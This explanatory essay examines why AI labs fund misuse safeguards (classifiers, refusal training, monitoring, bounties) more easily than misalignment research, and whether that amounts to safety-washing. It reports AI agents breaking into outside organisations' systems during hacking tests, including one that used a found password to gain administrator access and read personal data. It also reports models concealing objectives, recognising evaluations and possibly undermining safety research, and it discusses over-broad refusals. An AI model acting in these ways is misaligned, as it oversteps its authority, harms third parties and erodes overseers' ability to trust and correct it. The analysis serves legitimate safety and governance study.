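# Why AI labs find it easier to fund safeguards against misuse, and whether this is safety-washing

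## What misuse safeguards are and what they cost a lab

AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI models and sell access to millions of people they know little about. A few of those people want help with a crime. To stop them, labs filter the models' inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for signs of abuse, reserve some abilities for vetted customers, and train their models to refuse dangerous requests. These measures are called misuse safeguards. Observers disagree about why labs pay for them. Some suspect that labs favour this kind of safety work because it pays for itself, and that it makes them look safer than they are.

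### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked people trying to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press story that WDBO carried.

Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims or taking actions that its developer did not intend. In a 2026 case, some of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) compromised an outside party's systems during a test of hacking skill, though no criminal had directed them to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models and data online.

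*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) draws the same distinction, based on whether the adversary is the user or the AI. It defines misalignment more narrowly, as harm the AI causes knowingly, and classes harm it causes unknowingly as "mistakes". It sorts risks this way because stopping a malicious person often takes different measures from stopping a malicious AI. Reducing one risk can even increase the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that a model that faithfully does what its user wants is aligned in one common sense, but is also more useful to a user who wants something terrible.

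Some cases can be classed as both misuse and misalignment. Suppose a user asks for help breaking into a company's network, and a model trained to refuse such requests helps anyway. This is misuse because the user meant harm, but it also looks like misalignment because the model did what its developer had trained it not to do. Anthropic's alignment assessment for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched in June 2026, counted "cooperation with misuse" as misaligned behaviour, alongside deception. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research he had done at OpenAI, Richard Ngo argued for dropping the distinction altogether. The distinction is still useful for a question about budgets, because labs plan by it. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra, the model it released in September 2026, address two separate lists of dangers, one headed by malicious users and the other by the model's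 own unauthorised actions. But because the categories overlap, a lab can count the same refusal training under either one, so anyone comparing the two budgets has to check where it was counted.

### The safeguards, in the order a request meets them

The earliest safeguards, account checks and restricted access, decide who may use which abilities before anyone sends a request. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. The public got Fable, with all the safeguards on, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos, with some of them lifted. OpenAI has a similar scheme for security work called Daybreak. Its help page describes checks of identity and trust and two tiers of access, the higher of which doesn't take applications from individuals. The page also warns that a purchase alone does not guarantee admission, so OpenAI may turn away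 people who are willing to pay.

A request that gets past the account check reaches a model that the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests, using feedback from people or other AI systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on safeguards for Google's models, describes this refusal training as the first line of defence, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. Its weak point is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 percent, which still leaves about one in twelve for the next layer to catch.

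The next layer is the classifier, a separate model that reads the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. The user may still get an answer. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user was notified. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training a rival model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's reason for including distillation is that the copies could circulate without safeguards, but blocking it is also a way to stop competitors from copying the product.

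Monitoring after the fact is meant to find abuse that the live filters missed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) justifies it on the grounds that an offline classifier can run more slowly, so it can be larger and better than one that runs while the user waits. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. When monitoring finds a new jailbreak, the company can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days.

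Finally, labs pay bounties to outsiders who find and report flaws before an attacker uses them. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole subject rather than on a single question. The company estimated that a skilled tester would need about 50 hours to find a good one, so the top prize works out to about $520 an hour.

### What they cost

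Staff cost more than the bounties. Anthropic staff must vet by hand each customer who wants to work without the classifiers, checking that the organisation is legitimate, complies with company policy and keeps its own systems secure. OpenAI investigates newly found jailbreaks through a response programme that runs day and night. Both labs also pay outside testers to attack the safeguards, and Anthropic pays firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks and leaked access keys.

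Safeguards also require computation, because a classifier has to run on every request it guards, and nearly all of those requests are harmless. The Gemini paper warns that monitors that read text can add considerable delay and expense, and it recommends probes instead, which are small detectors that read the main model's internal activity. Anthropic's 2025 report illustrates how this pressure can affect a safeguard. The classifiers the company deployed were smaller than the ones it had tested in a public jailbreaking contest, and it aimed to have them block fewer harmless requests. It acknowledged that the deployed system might be less robust as a result. Misalignment work has similar expenses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitoring Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools comes "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

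Delaying a model that is otherwise ready costs a lab revenue. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, its first model at a new level of capability, only to selected defenders and infrastructure firms, and said everyone else would have to wait until the safeguards were good enough. It made that level of capability generally available in June, with Fable 5. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, but some of these were against the model itself, so misuse safeguards account for only part of that delay.

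A lab can release a model sooner by accepting a cruder filter. Anthropic said it did this with Fable, which it wanted to release as soon as it could safely manage, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". The result was false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request. Rerouting such a request to a weaker model is a milder version of the same problem. Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but the interventions were concentrated in particular fields, and most requests about biology or chemistry went to the older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused or rerouted some of their prompts, and that on one programming benchmark the fallback rate was 100 percent.

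In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), techtipsy, a software engineer, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security weaknesses in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found one with a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. To get an exemption, the engineer would have had to submit an identity document and wait several business days for a decision, with no guarantee of approval. The post says criminals can avoid this process by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's safeguards. This is one angry account, but the complaint is specific and comes from someone doing the defensive work that labs say they want to encourage.

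It is harder to establish how many such customers leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among different AI models, told Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, in part because of these interventions. His company benefits when customers spread their requests across models, which makes his account less reliable. Anthropic's decision to loosen its safeguards that September is better evidence that the complaints hurt. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) linked the decision to customers' concern over refusals, at a time when both labs were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised Claude Code users about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards, and biology safeguards that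 fire 85 percent less often on harmless elementary and medical questions. Some of the cyber reduction comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, rather than from more accurate safeguards.

The 30-day storage rule led some evaluators to withhold their private test questions from Fable 5. Anthropic later worked with more than 100 customers to design a replacement that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls. Safeguards also affect the benchmark results in Anthropic's sales material. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Anthropic had to score a task as zero whenever its safeguards intervened.

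Outsiders cannot add up these items. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by international experts, notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring.

### What "easier to fund" means

Banks readily pay for fraud detection because the losses it prevents would appear in their own accounts. The claim is that misuse safeguards are easier to fund for the same reason. A request for ten engineers and a share of the computing budget is easier to approve when a manager can name a return that the company itself will see, such as a launch that can go ahead or a large customer who stays. For Fable 5, the return was the launch, because Anthropic had made stronger safeguards the condition for selling models that capable to the public.

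A researcher who wants two years to find out whether some future model would conceal its aims has a harder case to make. The result might matter more than any filter, but most of the benefit would go to people outside the company, perhaps long after the budget year, and the work is difficult to tie to a product. The difference is one of degree, because Astra's release also waited on protections against misalignment. Misuse safeguards are easier to argue for in a funding meeting, but that doesn't mean they end up with more money.

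A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a lab's published policy, its frontier safety framework, requires stronger safeguards. It can strengthen the manager's case because the lab has already said publicly that it will pay for those safeguards once a model crosses the threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level.

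Brand safety means keeping a product from producing output that embarrasses the company or its customers. An airline that puts a chatbot on its website, for example, does not want it swearing at passengers or joking about crashes. Such output is less harmful than serious misuse, but it would lead the airline to cancel the contract. Labs prevent both largely with the same tools, mainly refusal training and classifiers. The same spending can therefore buy some of each, and it is hard to tell from outside which one the lab intended.

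Safety-washing means overstating how much a piece of work improves AI safety in order to gain trust. Both the overstatement and that purpose are required, so a lab that buys a filter for purely commercial reasons and describes it accurately is not safety-washing.

There are three compatible explanations for why labs fund misuse safeguards: the safeguards produce results managers can measure, they protect sales and reputation, and governments ask for them. People who accept all three can still disagree about whether the labs are safety-washing. Critics say the labs are, because they advertise profitable work as though it dealt with the dangers that matter most. Defenders say the money is well spent, because misuse is already a real danger and a filter bought for profit can still stop an attacker.

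## The view that safeguards are funded because their results can be measured

Managers like to fund what they can check, which on this view gives a misuse team an advantage in every budget round. The team can report that 86 in 100 attacks got through before its work and about 4 in 100 afterwards, that few customers noticed, and how much the computing bill rose. It can also promise better figures by the end of the quarter. A team studying whether future models might deceive their developers has no comparable figures. This explanation doesn't assume that anyone is cynical. An executive who worried equally about both dangers would still find the misuse team's request easier to approve, because she could tell a year later whether the spending had worked.

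### Attack success, false refusals and computing overhead

The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that get harmful help. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that are refused. Computing overhead is the extra computation a safeguard needs, as a percentage of what the model uses without it, so an overhead of 20 percent turns a $100 computing bill into $120.

A team can always improve one of these figures by making another worse. A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer picks the score at which it blocks. A stricter cut-off stops more attacks but also more harmless requests, such as help with chemistry homework. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests it blocks out of caution, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A filter that refused everything would have an attack success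 rate of zero, so that rate means little without the other two figures.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the best-documented case, a system that a team at Anthropic built. The team began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not discuss. It allows recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. A language model then wrote thousands of examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and the team made more by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The team used the examples to train one classifier to read what the user sends and another to read what the model writes. The second scores the answer word by word and can stop it halfway. When a new danger turns up, the team can edit the constitution, generate new examples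 and retrain the classifiers.

Anthropic tested the system in two ways, and summaries often conflate the results. In the first test, it invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers worked for an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product.

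The best-known figures come from the second test, which was automated and used a later, more lenient version of the classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's own summary, describes a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that worked from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the rise amounts to about 19 extra refusals, too few to distinguish from chance.

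The 86 percent figure also depends on which attacks were counted. Sharma and colleagues had removed any prompt that failed against a model with no safety training, so the remaining attacks were already known to work on an unprotected model. When they instead took a random sample of what the human testers had typed, attacks on the ordinary safety-trained model succeeded only about 14 percent of the time, and the two classifiers together reduced that to 0.5 percent. Both sets of figures show a large improvement, but the starting point depends on attacks chosen by the team doing the work.

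These measurements cost little. Anthropic paid the human testers $95,000, about $20 per estimated hour. In February 2025 it added a public challenge on chemical weapons and paid a total of $55,000 to the four participants who got through all eight questions, one of them with a true universal jailbreak. For $150,000 in prizes, the company learned roughly how long a skilled person needs to break its filter. It is hard to think of a misalignment question that anyone could answer as well for that price.

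### The successor, and how far its numbers can be trusted

Eleven months later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. This made attacks harder but increased compute use by half. They then added a first check that uses little compute. In the final version, this check is a probe on the main model's internal activity, which screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent to the classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total compute overhead of about 1 percent, down from 23.7 percent for the first generation.

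The paper compares four systems. A "serious breach" is an attack that got usable answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The last column is the refusal rate multiplied out.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious breaches per million test queries | Refusals per million real queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 730 |
| Single classifier reading question and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 380 |
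| Cheap classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 360 |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 500 |

The fall in cost is very large, and nothing in the paper casts doubt on it. The other columns are less reliable than they look. The 5.1 in the last row comes from a single breach in about 198,000 queries. By the usual statistics for rare events, that is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1 and 28 per million, a range that includes the rates of every other system in the table. One breach is too little data to show that the final version is the most robust of the four, though it may well be.

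The size of the reported fall in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic says in its summary that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent. Cunningham and colleagues measured the previous generation's refusal rate themselves and got 0.073 percent, which makes the fall about a third. The two intermediate systems also refused fewer queries than the final one. Their figure counts every refused query, including any that deserved refusal.

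In 2025, the developers of the first-generation system presented its 23.7 percent overhead and 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals as proof that it was practical to deploy. In 2026, the successor paper said nearly the same figures had "limited the deployment viability" of that system. The standard had risen, as usually happens when a team has a measurable target it can keep beating.

Later work at Anthropic follows the same pattern. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude judge the safety of each conversation just after replying. The method flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94 percent of the most urgent ones, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. Because these percentages are based on another classifier's judgments, they don't count misuse that both systems miss. The paper also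 reports that the method has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found, which is better evidence than the percentages.

Some of these numbers do change within a quarter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by 7 August, two months after Fable 5 launched, staff had rewritten the constitution of its biology filter with advice from outside experts, retrained the filter, and cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. A figure was available even sooner for the defence against a jailbreak that had led to US export controls on Fable 5. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

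### A million harmless requests a day

If a lab handled a million harmless requests a day, the 2025 prototype, at 44 percent, would have turned away 440,000 of them. The version with 0.38 points of extra refusals would turn away 3,800 more a day than before. A refusal rate of 0.05 percent would mean 500 a day, or about 180,000 a year.

Suppose that 100 of the million requests are real attacks, and that the filter stops 95 of them. It blocks 595 requests that day, 500 of them from people who did nothing wrong. So even with a false refusal rate of one in two thousand, about five in six blocks would be mistakes. The filter could still be well worth having, since one of those 95 attacks might have been very bad. But a sales department will hear from the 500, especially those in certain trades. Sharma and colleagues found that the extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than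 on general traffic.

The measured rate also depends on the denominator. Anthropic's figure of under 5 percent for Fable was a share of sessions, and a session can contain many requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its index of economically useful work, Fable fell back to the weaker model on about 8 percent of tasks. Neither figure is wrong, but a team defending its budget would naturally quote the lower one.

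Anthropic has also started to rate the severity of jailbreaks numerically. Its draft scale, published after Fable's return, scores a cyber jailbreak on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. The sum sets a level from 0 to 4, which staff may raise but not lower. The scale's stated purpose is to let developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. It would also make it easy for a safeguards team to cite results in a budget request, such as having closed every level 4 jailbreak within a week.

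### How a threshold turns research into a condition of release

Managers are more easily persuaded by a number when a launch depends on it, and frontier safety frameworks create that dependence. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy paired levels of dangerous ability with required protections, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company promised to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

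That version was in force in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the release of Claude Opus 4. Staff first tested how much the model could help novices with weapons and compared the results with the company's threshold. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could not rule that out, and its rule required the same safeguards as if the model had crossed it. The deployment standard called for protections robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model, and set criteria for testing, monitoring, fixing flaws quickly and vetting exempt customers. Anthropic had to argue in writing that it met the standard before it could launch the model.

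Constitutional Classifiers went through that process in under four months. They were a research result with a public challenge in February and the main filter on Anthropic's strongest model in May. Sharma and colleagues say they did the work as part of the scaling policy's commitments, so the threshold had shaped the research agenda before any model reached it. A manager deciding whether to fund the research then has to ask whether the company wants to ship in May, rather than whether the research is worth its cost.

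OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) follows much the same sequence. A model is "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. It is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to attacks, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI may not release a model at that level until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. In July 2025, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definite proof that it had reached that level. Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a short Bloomberg notice, reported that in December the company was assuming its upcoming models could pose a "high" risk, and was training them to handle harmful requests safely as one of several layers of protection. A team that builds such layers can therefore get funding before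 anyone has tested the model they will protect.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one for misuse, staff write a case that their mitigations are adequate, and an internal governance body must accept that case before the model's general release.

The sequence is less mechanical than it sounds, because none of these companies publishes the score a safeguard must reach. Anthropic conceded in 2025 that it is "difficult to identify a quantitative or precise target" for the robustness of its safeguards. It settled on placing "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to a weapon, and offered as evidence that each successful participant in its public challenge had needed at least 33 hours. That is probably a significant obstacle for a bored teenager, but probably not for a group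 with months to spend. The safeguards team can measure the hours, but the company decides how many are enough, and it wants to launch.

### Misuse thresholds and misalignment thresholds

If measurability drives funding, frameworks should be more specific about misuse than about misalignment, and mostly they are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as current on 2 December 2026, covers both in one table. In the row on helping novices make chemical or biological weapons, the company's plan lists things to build and maintain, including classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Those initial classifiers, a research result from 2025, are now the minimum standard for later models.

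The misalignment row covers models that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, so that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. For these models, the company plans to publish reports describing their capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. A manager could meet this reporting commitment with a few good researchers and no new system, although the policy also recommends, for the whole industry, a strong argument that sabotage won't happen.

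The contrast is similar at the other two labs. OpenAI's 2025 framework set High and Critical levels for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It left dangers such as a model undermining its own safeguards among its "research categories", which have no such levels, though it did list protections against a misaligned model. Google DeepMind went further and defined two levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first when the company can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. At that level, the company proposed an automatic monitor on the model's written reasoning. For models that could evade such a monitor, it pointed to research still in progress.

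Like the criteria for misalignment, the weapons thresholds rely on inexact words, "significantly" and "meaningful". These are easier to apply because staff can give some novices a model and others only a search engine, then compare their plans. The most numerical threshold in Anthropic's table concerns models that automate AI research rather than weapons. A model meets it if, for example, it could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if it plausibly helps to double the pace of AI progress. Crossing that threshold commits Anthropic to systematic alignment assessments and to logging all its critical AI development work. So a lab can set a definite trigger for alignment spending, but it finds it hard to write a definite test of whether the spending succeeded.

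### An economic model of the problem

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, sets out economists' standard account of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. An employee divides effort between several tasks. The employer cares about all of them but can tie pay only to the results it sees. If effort on one task leaves less for another, a bonus for the visible task makes the employee work harder but also draws effort away from the other tasks. For example, teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores teach to the test and do less to encourage curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when the unmeasured task matters enough, an employer may do best to offer no bonus at all, even for a task it can measure perfectly.

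Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. A lab's safety staff have 10 units of effort. They spend *a* on blocking attacks and *m* on misalignment, and the value to the world is

4√*a* + 6√*m*.

The square roots mean that extra effort on a task adds less value the more effort it already has, just as the first filter does more good than the tenth. The larger number in front of *m* reflects an assumption that misalignment work is worth more. Extra effort adds value at a rate of 2/√*a* for *a* and 3/√*m* for *m*, and the best division makes these rates equal. That gives *m* = 2.25*a*, and since the two must add to 10, *a* is about 3.1 and *m* about 6.9. The total value is 22.8.

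If the lab measures and rewards only *a*, the staff spend all 10 units on blocking attacks, and the value falls to 4√10, or 12.6, a loss of 45 percent. If the lab instead paid a flat salary and the staff split their time equally, they would produce 22.4, nearly the best possible, so in this example a bonus for the measurable task does far more damage than no bonus.

The result depends on the weights. Swapping the 4 and the 6 makes blocking attacks the more valuable task, and rewarding it alone then yields 19.0 out of a possible 22.8, a loss of only 17 percent. People who think misuse is the main danger therefore have less reason to worry that the incentives favor blocking attacks.

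Sharma and colleagues' experiment includes a small real example of the same effect. They paid testers based on scores from an automatic grader, which compared each answer with a list of expected details. The most successful testers mainly exploited the grader, getting answers that scored well but that the researchers considered much less useful than the scores implied. The researchers wanted to find out whether anyone could get dangerous help, but they were partly paying for skill at getting high scores.

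The model fits a lab badly in one respect. It assumes that staff follow the rewards, but many people who work on AI safety took the job because they worry about misalignment and would work on it for a flat salary. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest a remedy that labs partly use, which is to put the measurable and unmeasurable tasks in separate jobs. Anthropic's classifiers came from a team that worked only on safeguards, so their success took no hours from alignment researchers. But somebody has to divide people and computing power between the teams. If that person's own standing depends on launches and on figures that a board can read, the same distortion will affect how they divide those resources. The model predicts the direction of the distortion but not its size, which only the labs' budgets could show.

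### Numbers for misalignment

Alignment researchers can fairly reply that their work produces numbers too. Anthropic's automated alignment assessment scores each new model, and at the launch of Mythos 5 the company reported that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was low and close to that of Opus 4.8. Managers can compare these scores across models, much as they compare attack success rates. The scores can also improve quickly. Anthropic had Claude train models, without human direction, to do better on public benchmarks covering ten kinds of alignment failure, and for all ten Claude found fixes that raised the score without making the model less capable. If an AI system can do this, it is no longer true that alignment work can't show results within a quarter.

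The strong form of the view is therefore false, but a weaker form is still defensible, because misuse tests and misalignment tests provide different kinds of evidence. When Anthropic pays people to attack a filter, it learns how well the filter holds up against people who are trying to beat it and are reasonably similar to the attackers it fears. In a misalignment test, the possible adversary is the model being tested. A model that recognises the test could behave well until it ends, and would then get the same low score as a safe model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes.

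Benchmarks also measure only the failures that somebody has thought of. The Risk Report assesses the rest through a chain of qualitative judgements. It judges severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has yet noticed to be "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misalignment in training, an examination of how the current models were trained, and the alignment assessment. This is a serious way to reason under uncertainty and probably the best available, but an executive can't set a numerical target for a judgement like "very unlikely" and would have trouble telling whether it had improved.

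Misuse figures are incomplete too, since a filter's score leaves out attacks that nobody has tried. But the team can keep correcting these figures from live traffic, because catching some of the criminals who use the model shows what the filter missed. Running a model also exposes some misalignment, as when OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during a test, but a model that was good at hiding its aims would leave little evidence.

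The newest misuse measures are starting to have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues' monitor asks Claude whether the conversation it has just had was harmful. The monitor's 78 percent result is useful only if Claude answers honestly, and determining whether a model answers honestly is the alignment team's job.

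## The view that safeguards are funded because they protect sales

A low attack success rate attracts funding only if the company cares how many attacks succeed. The commercial explanation is that it cares because successful attacks can hurt its business. If someone gets harmful help from a model, the harm becomes public, and reporters or police trace it to the company's product, then customers may cancel, investors may sell, or a court may award damages. A filter that blocks the harmful answer prevents all of this, so a finance department can justify paying for it as a way to prevent losses.

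### From a harmful answer to a lost contract

The company loses money from an incident only if the public hears of it, someone traces it to the company, and customers or courts then act, so some harms matter far more to the company than others. For example, suppose a filter cuts the chance of a serious incident this year by 5 percentage points. Suppose also that, after an incident, the chances of these three steps are 90, 80 and 50 percent, each given the one before, and that the company loses $2 billion if all three happen. The filter is then worth 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $36 million, to the company.

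Now suppose some alignment research cuts the chance of an equally bad but less visible harm by the same 5 points, such as AI agents at thousands of firms doing work that looks right but isn't. If the harm has a 30 percent chance of becoming public and a 20 percent chance of being traced to the company, the research is worth $3 million to the company. If the harm would surface only after ten years, and the company discounts future money at 15 percent a year, that value falls to about $0.7 million.

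A diffuse harm may never reduce a lab's sales. It may go unnoticed because it looks like ordinary bad work. If people do notice it, they may be unable to tell whose model caused it, since most firms use several. And if every lab's models have the same flaw, customers can't punish one lab by switching to another. Misuse is easier to trace because it often leaves a saved conversation on a particular account.

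A company can lose only what it is worth, so a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion costs shareholders no more than one that just bankrupts the firm. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper, and it applies to misuse as much as to misalignment. A concern for sales therefore explains filters against fake nude images better than it explains filters against biological weapons, which could do far more damage than any company could pay for. Labs spend heavily on the biological filters anyway, so they must have another reason.

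### What Anthropic told investors about misuse

Companies rarely publish their reasoning about such losses, but US law requires them to tell investors what could go wrong when they first offer shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, contains more than 90 pages of these warnings. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put their length at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The length doesn't prove that Anthropic worries more than Meta did, because detailed warnings also protect a company from shareholders who later complain that it misled them.

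Anthropic's warnings to investors about misuse closely follow the commercial argument. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company said it would suffer if bad actors did damage with its models, "or if our model guardrails or safeguards fail to prevent such misuse". It named malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and added that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. It also conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It expected a safety incident to bring intervention by regulators and damage its reputation. A few customers and distributors bring in a large share of its revenue, so losing even one could hurt its business.

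One of the warnings weakens the commercial case for safeguards. Anthropic wrote that a serious incident at any leading lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models weren't involved. So a lab that pays for good filters can still lose sales because a rival didn't, and the rival bears only part of the damage its carelessness causes. Each lab therefore has some reason to spend less on safeguards than would be best for the labs as a group, and each would gain from rules that made the others spend more.

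Anthropic also estimated in the prospectus that people who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it restricted them or closed their accounts. Van Ess (2026), in *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*, calculated that this was at least $814 million, using only the $16.3 billion that Anthropic had earned in the first half of the year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that an amended filing added about $17 billion for the third quarter. Including that revenue raises the estimate to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

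Much of this may have nothing to do with crime, because the figure covers breaches of Anthropic's commercial terms as well as its usage policy. Those terms forbid, for example, using Claude to build a competing model. Still, the figure shows that enforcement costs Anthropic money. Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement could slow its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The cost is probably lower than the lost revenue, because Anthropic is short of computing power and can sell a banned customer's share to someone else.

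### Misalignment in the same document

Anthropic wrote a good deal about misalignment in its prospectus, which it would hardly have done if labs worried about sales and sales depended only on misuse. It disclosed that, during tests of hacking skill, four of its models had got into outside organisations' systems without permission. In one case an early version of a model couldn't abort an impossible task, so it used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing aims beyond their assigned tasks.

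Other passages concern dangers that are harder to see. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quotes a warning that models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic told investors that it may therefore become worse at measuring alignment. It added that Claude does a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work.

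The AI safety blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still thought the document made the problem sound routine. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats alignment issues mostly as "prosaic", meaning ordinary business problems. The key sentence is passive, as he says. It begins "Concerns have been raised" and attributes those concerns to people inside and outside the company without saying whether the company shares them. "Prosaic" is less fair to the passage about models that hide their objectives, which few other companies could have written. But even that passage ends with a business risk, because it is part of a list of risks to an investment.

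Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic understated how much it is willing to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. If so, the prospectus makes the company look more commercially minded than it is. Anthropic's legal form also suggests that profit isn't its only aim. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its founders will also hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, so outside investors couldn't easily force them to cut a safety team. The prospectus therefore shows that misuse safeguards make commercial sense, but it doesn't show that Anthropic funds them for that reason.

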